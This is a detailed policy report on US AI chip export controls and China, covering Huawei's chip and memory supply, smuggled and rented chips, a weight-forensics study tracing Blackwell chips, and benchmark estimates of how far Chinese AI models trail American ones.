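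McGuire reached a similar answer a year earlier from the two companies' published plans. He put Huawei's computing power in 2026 at under 3% of Nvidia's in his median case and at 4 or 5% in his high case. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 matches the number of chips in the high case, which McGuire had considered very aggressive. An estimate of Huawei's chip output can therefore be wrong while the estimate of its computing power relative to Nvidia's remains roughly right. That percentage is probably lower in practice because Huawei's software is less mature. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, although its peak speed is about 80% of the H100's.

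### Why processors are hard to make and memory is scarce

Huawei's newest chip is weaker than its predecessor. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve the yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, then

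yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, the formula gives a yield of about 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres and 18% for one of 665. The 35% figure is close to the yield of about 40% that insiders report for advanced chips made with DUV machines, against the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

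SMIC also makes chips more slowly than TSMC. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend processors, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

Even so, SMIC can probably print enough processors for now. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them to get millions of dies a month. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), which calls for stricter controls, also expects China's DUV machines to be able to produce millions of high-end dies in 2026. Because of the loophole for older machines, the equipment controls limit the quality of China's processors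 much more than their number.

Memory is scarcer. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei also got around the chip rules to obtain about 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC. Its 2025 output therefore relied heavily on foreign parts. The HBM rule had not yet had much effect, so that output is not evidence that the rule failed.

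It is unclear how much of the HBM shortage Chinese suppliers can make up. Epoch AI's model relies on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, rapidly expanding its HBM production during 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said who makes the HBM it ships. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Without any stockpiled or smuggled memory, its estimate of Chinese chip production in 2026 would fall to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output, and three-quarters of those chips would have the slower memory.

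Prices also point to a shortage. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in September that Chinese AI chips had risen in price by 20 to 50% in two months. Huawei's list price for the 950DT passed 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, nearly twice what Epoch AI had assumed. HBM is scarce worldwide, so the controls are only partly responsible, but they force Chinese buyers onto a grey market where it costs even more. Huawei's Eric Xu acknowledged in October that the company could not make enough chips even for Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

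### Did the controls hold China back or speed it up?

Supporters of the equipment controls consider them the most effective part of the policy. AI Frontiers supposes that, without them, SMIC would have bought many EUV machines, attracted heavy state investment and become second only to TSMC in advanced chips, and CXMT would have found it easier to make HBM. Some critics of chip bans agree. ITIF (2025), a think tank that thinks broad bans hasten China's rise, calls allied controls on chipmaking tools a far more effective way to slow that rise.

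The claim about SMIC becoming second in the world seems too confident. Samsung and Intel have been free to buy EUV machines and are still far behind TSMC in AI chips. It is more certain that SMIC would be making better processors now if it had EUV. The step down from the 910C to the 950 is good evidence of this, because the designer was the same and the main change was the factory.

The opposing view is that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers win domestic customers, which subsidies had largely failed to do. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* notes that Beijing has put an estimated $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, yet local firms had only 10 to 15% of the Chinese equipment market before the controls. Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign tools because they were better, but the fear of losing access to them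 gave chipmakers a reason to buy local tools and help improve them. The local share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Figures from the broker Bernstein, as cited by Hindustan Times, are lower but also show a rise, from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

According to the CSIS paper, the gains probably came mostly from equipment for making older kinds of chips, much of which foreign firms could still sell. That suggests fear of future controls, government orders to buy Chinese, and the older drive for self-sufficiency together mattered more than the controls already in force.

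The local share also varies greatly by type of tool. Chinese firms supply about 40% of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition, but they have made much less progress in lithography. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports plans for about five Chinese-made immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 90 a year China has been importing. A Chinese EUV prototype exists but has not made any chips.

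The controls are reducing China's chip output now, but they also give Chinese toolmakers the customers they need to make the controls less effective later. Brown expects lithography to be the last tool China masters, some time in the 2030s. He calculated that if China replaced all other foreign equipment but imported no more lithography machines, it would make only about a tenth as many AI chips as the US through 2035, even if it used every machine it has for them. If lithography imports continued at the 2024–25 rate, China could come close to parity in about ten years under some assumptions.

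Epoch AI estimates that, in an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its output in 2026. That would be only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### The cost to equipment makers

Chinese factories rushed to buy foreign chipmaking equipment while they could, so foreign toolmakers did not lose sales in China at first. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that each of the leading toolmakers it examined more than doubled the share of its revenue from Chinese state-owned companies over the same two years.

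Toolmakers' losses in China are mainly sales they think they would otherwise have made. In a 2025 CSIS study, many said their sales there were still growing, but significantly more slowly than if Chinese customers were not replacing American equipment. That is plausible, but the companies have an interest in looser rules, and the study could not observe what they would have sold otherwise. The worry for US policy is that these sales help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead of Chinese ones.

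Under the MATCH Act, a US bill, allies would have 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to match American controls on a wider range of equipment, including immersion DUV machines (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to restrict sales by that ally's companies. The bill also covers repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15% (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

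A servicing ban would also affect China sooner than a ban on new sales. IO+ reports that Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. But a lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times predicts that a Chinese company would then hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. The Dutch government is lobbying against the bill, and in early December 2026 Congress had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

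## How much controlled computing power reaches Chinese developers anyway?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates that Chinese developers had access to the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s in late 2026, according to ServerNews. The estimate counts chips in China and those rented elsewhere. By then, the US had required licences to export chips like the H100 to China for four years.

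The table gives a rough figure for each source in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by peak arithmetic speed.

| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range or caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips, to the end of 2025 | about 1.2 million | Includes about 220,000 from H20s |
| Chinese-made chips, 2026 | about 1.1 million | Forecast for the full year |
| Licensed sales, 2026 | 70,000 to 100,000 | Inferred from Nvidia's revenue; BIS approved far more |
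| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips rented abroad, late 2026 | 1 to 1.2 million | Between a fifth and a quarter of China's total |

These figures add up to about 4.2 million without counting any chips smuggled in 2026, which is fairly close to the Institute's total. Agreement between estimates can mislead, though, as two analyses from earlier in 2026 show. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis reached the same figure, but its result depends on an assumption about how heavily the chips are used. It estimated that the work Chinese chips have to do, from chatbots to surveillance, needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30%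 would give 1.9 million.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022, including chips it makes itself. The US has 72%. Epoch AI relies on customs records, which show where a chip went but not who rents it. Chinese developers use closer to 13% of the world total if a quarter of their computing power comes from rented chips.

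Some of China's chips arrived before the US restricted them. Chinese companies still own A800s and H800s from before October 2023, and they spent almost $18 billion on roughly 1.5 million H20s between that chip's launch in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. Each H20 has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed.

### Licensed sales and Beijing's import limits

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of chip export licences. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868 of them by 11 May, across 21 applications, as Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports. It approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted and everything Tencent, Baidu and BYD asked for.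 The Pentagon now lists all four companies as linked to China's military, although Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* notes that only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales.

Few of the approved chips arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) says that by May about ten companies had clearance but none had received an H200. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Financial Express (2026). That figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H100, H200 and H20. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company had stopped these shipments and left them out of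 its sales forecast.

Beijing caused much of the shortfall. The Indian Express reports that Chinese regulators withheld approval for large imports of the H200 because they wanted the country to depend less on American technology. According to Reuters, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Beijing had also restricted imports of the H20 after the US agreed in July 2025 to allow sales again.

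The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, $2.4 billion buys about 70,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $20 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number. Sales of about 70,000 would at least be consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each.

US rules therefore held back the 2.5 million chips that BIS had not approved by May, as well as everything newer than the H200, and China blocked most of the rest. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Chinese customs could not have stopped them. BIS returned those applications without acting on them.

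A calculation shows how much was at stake. Suppose that Chinese companies had received 880,000 chips, all of them H200s, and could run them as one cluster. Each performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If the cluster achieved 40% of that, its speed would be

880,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest known one, would take about 17 days.

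No Chinese developer could have used all 880,000 approved chips together, because BIS spread the approvals over many competing companies with separate data centres. Some of the chips were AMD's, which use different software and can't easily share a training job with Nvidia's. Housing them all at one site would take around a gigawatt of electricity and a network fast enough to keep the chips from waiting for each other's results. By comparison, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

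*Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approvals of 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba and Tencent and a similar number for ByteDance. At the same efficiency, a single company with 75,000 H200s would need about six and a half months for the run. With the 10,000 that a large company reportedly received, the run would take four years.

### Chips rented abroad

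Renting chips abroad avoided both governments' limits on imports. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A smaller Chinese company, INF Tech, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

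The Institute for Progress expects rented chips to provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. It adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity, then calculates the cloud's share. The figures in ServerNews are 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million for 2027. The 2026 share is therefore 22%, somewhat less than a quarter.

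Cloud companies rarely say who their customers are, so the count of rented chips is the weakest part of this estimate. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* instead used Epoch AI's tracking of data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. Those sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at about a fifth in November, after estimating more than a third in April with an earlier model.

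Rented chips matter more for training than this share suggests, because they are in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. This should make the November 2026 rule on remote access easier to enforce, since BIS can start with a few large landlords. But DayOne, which runs two of those sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a popular short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the company is ByteDance. If so, the rule's effect on those two sites depends largely on how BIS interprets its exemption for recommender systems.

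ChinaTalk estimates from its modelling that, by the end of 2028, each additional 10% of China's rented capacity that the rule stops would delay growth in China's supply of computing power for advanced training by just over a month. ChinaTalk also reports that, shortly before the rule came out, Oracle dropped a deal to rent Tencent 100,000 chips, reportedly for five years, after US officials raised concerns. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The Institute for Progress's forecast for 2027 predates the rule, so it is probably too high if BIS enforces the rule.

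### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most thorough public estimate of smuggling, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the computing power then in China and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI combined two methods. The first starts from court documents and press reports, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. The researchers reduced this figure to allow for false claims and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling has been discovered. The result was about 530,000. The second method, which multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, gave about 700,000.

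The first estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of discovery, which the researchers based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. They consider rates from 10 to 80% plausible. The estimate also depends on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for about 250,000 of the 282,000. Other published estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at around 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weak evidence, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about sellers from the same CNAS study.

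Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain part of the gap.

In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department has charged several employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, though it alleges that most of the front company's servers went there. Other cases are much smaller. One plea deal covers 1,776 H100s, and C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for a total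 of $1.7 million.

Inspecting a data centre when it opens doesn't prevent this trade. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes a method that people familiar with the matter told The Information about. Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the servers in Southeast Asia. Dealers then took them apart, got them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China, where DeepSeek allegedly used them. The dealers preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to move. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such data centres.

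Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most disputed case. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s, because most appear to be Blackwells, which are more powerful. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The missing chips could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

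According to ChinaTalk, later reports put Megaspeed's purchases at $7.5 billion or more, and the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. But critics have faulted Commerce for deciding not to put the company on the Entity List. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board soon reinstated him under pressure from President Trump, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk also doubts whether Commerce will enforce the new rule.

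### Do published weights show training on banned chips?

In November 2026, the research group UnemploymentLabs, led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, released a study of model weights that Chinese companies had published. The study found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026.

The method relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training begins. A computer generates them from a starting number, called a seed, and the same seed on the same kind of chip always produces the same numbers. The chip divides the job among its processor cores, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many cores it has. Hopper chips have 132 cores and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Each core handles up to 2,048 threads,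 or parallel strands of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*.

In simplified terms, a Hopper chip fills 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 positions before its first thread starts a second round. A chip with 148 cores fills 303,104. With the same seed, the two chips produce identical numbers up to position 270,336 and different ones after that.

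Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few almost untouched. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip to find the ones that reproduced those few, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). When they tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on real hardware, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights they had selected, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, as Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) reports.

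This is strong evidence that Blackwell chips created the starting weights. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that their result "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". The inference is reasonable, because a company would have little reason to prepare a model on one kind of chip and then move the whole run to another. The researchers are not confident in their estimates of how many chips each company used.

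Researchers can't tell from the weights where the chips were. A Chinese company could have rented them in Malaysia, which was generally legal at the time, or used smuggled ones at home. In July 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of doing both, saying it had obtained Blackwell servers and used others in Thailand. The study's findings are consistent with either explanation, so they don't improve estimates of smuggling.

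A Hopper result doesn't show that a company complied with export controls either. The newest models that the study examined from Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi matched Hopper chips, but the test can't distinguish a smuggled H100 from an H800, which was once legal to export to China.

DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he doesn't name, checked the results. His group published its code, but in mid-November the public files lacked data for two of the six models, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real chips. The Vanguard found no comment from the four Chinese companies.

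### Location checks and pending bills

Location checks on chips would make it harder for dealers to move servers after an inspection. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require such checks on controlled chips. Nvidia has been developing its own tracking feature for Blackwell and later chips, according to a Reuters report that The Decoder cites.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away, which would rule out mainland China. A slow reply would prove little, because a poor connection also causes delay, and a chip kept offline would not reply at all. The check also would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Johor.

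For rented chips, BIS needs information about customers. Before the November rule, its enforcement arm had already begun mapping how Chinese AI companies get access to Nvidia hardware abroad, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on such rentals that BIS had supported. It had not become law by November.

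## Have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

The chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but no published study has measured by how much. Most independent estimates put the best Chinese models of 2026 about six to eight months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers say that a shortage of chips holds them back. But they also have less money and smaller teams than their American rivals, and they were already behind in early 2023, before the controls had much effect.

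### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests into one score. American developers have made every top-scoring model since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Researchers measure such a lag by finding the date when an American model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on its release in December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. The margin of error is about three points either way. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so three points equal two or three months of progress. The lag also depends on when models are released. Other Chinese models had scored about 145 since July 2025, so a comparison made that summer would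 have shown a much shorter lag.

The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It tested the model on nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then combined the results with a method from school testing. Each model has a capability and each task a difficulty, and

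probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times higher. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own choice of tests made the model look only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which developers could not easily have prepared for. On one of these non-public tests, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

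In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a narrower comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, the two models did about as well as American models released four or five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model almost seven months older.

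AISI's overall estimate is therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The range slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek is. DeepSeek did worse in the simulated attack than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best American model even then. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few.

| Measure | What it compares | Lag |
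|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best US models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |

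CAISI's two July figures come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rates the model as comparable to GPT-5.2 in general ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap for the newer GLM-5.3 and warned that the gap could widen to nine months.

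President Trump claimed in September 2026 that the US led China by a year or more. The gap Epoch AI measured was that long at its widest, but all the 2026 measurements are much shorter. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Trump could still be right about models that American companies have built but not released, which outsiders can't test.

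Other reports make the gap look small. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% comes from a single leaderboard, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Such percentages depend heavily on how hard the test is. On another index, which Ahmed cites, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in November and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%.

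### Why a lag of open models is not a lag of Chinese models

AISI compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. It chose the two strongest open models it could find, both of which were Chinese. But some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and some American ones are open, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If an American company published the weights of its best model, open models would no longer lag behind closed ones, but China would be as far behind as before.

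According to Epoch AI, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two averages cover different periods, so the difference between them is not evidence that China has caught up by three months.

The four-month figure may also understate how far behind open models are. They trailed by 8 points on average, which is about seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. Both results can be right if American models improved unusually fast in early 2026. A big jump by the leader immediately widens the gap in points, even though the leader passed the follower's current level only recently.

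### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that within hours it became the first Chinese model to top a well-known coding leaderboard. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who thought it could cut the American lead to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

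A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint test of the model's cyber skills, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). One main part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The worst kind lets the attacker run any code on the target. The Decoder gives the American average on this part. The other main part used AISI's simulated company network.

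| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into the worst kind of attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3 also trailed older American models such as GPT-5.5, from April, which had scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report. This comparison is rough because GLM-5.2's score differs by about three points between the two reports.

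The institutes call their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have. The simulated network also has no defenders.

The model's cyber skills may not be typical of its overall ability either. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator thezvi judged the model at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He noted that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and that its size explains many of its gains. It was the largest open model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

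Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in coding but left a wide one in cyber skills. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the weak cyber results. This seems plausible because American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their models' answers would learn less about attacks than about ordinary programming.

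### Signs of a shortage

Chinese developers have said for years that they lack computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's engineers later wrote that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because they had trained it with less computing power. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote much of theirs to research for the next generation.

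The most telling case is Tencent, which told investors in late 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. It was short of chips rather than money.

Delays to model releases are harder to interpret. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed source who blamed this partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. The new American rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027, but it took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely to have caused the original delay. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, and a source estimated that Kimi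 K4 could slip to mid-2027. These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and a company with a late release has a reason to blame American restrictions.

Access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 was also spotty in its first days, according to thezvi. Heavy demand can overload American companies' services too, so this is only weak evidence of the effect of the controls.

The gap in training compute is easier to see. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, some of which it labels speculative.

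| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

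Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's training compute. Even Qwen3-Max, by far the largest Chinese run in the table, used less than GPT-4 did two and a half years earlier. All three Chinese models easily beat GPT-4, so their developers had found ways to get more capability from each operation.

### How developers make up for it

One way is to design a model that uses only part of itself at a time. In a "mixture of experts", the model contains many small networks and sends each piece of text to a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for any request, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. The saving follows from a common rule of thumb:

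training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so the rule gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹², or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of that size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many operations, though it would probably also have been somewhat better.

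Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022 China's research shifted, in relative terms, towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less computing power.

Efficiency alone can't close the gap, because American laboratories can use the same methods. Moonshot says its new design turns extra computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the one in Kimi K2. If that is true and nobody copied the design, a sixteenfold disadvantage would shrink to about sixfold. But Chinese developers publish many of their best ideas along with their model weights, and a laboratory with more chips gains more from a good idea than one with few.

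In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which is cheaper than finding new methods. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to companies including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and credits the model's architecture.

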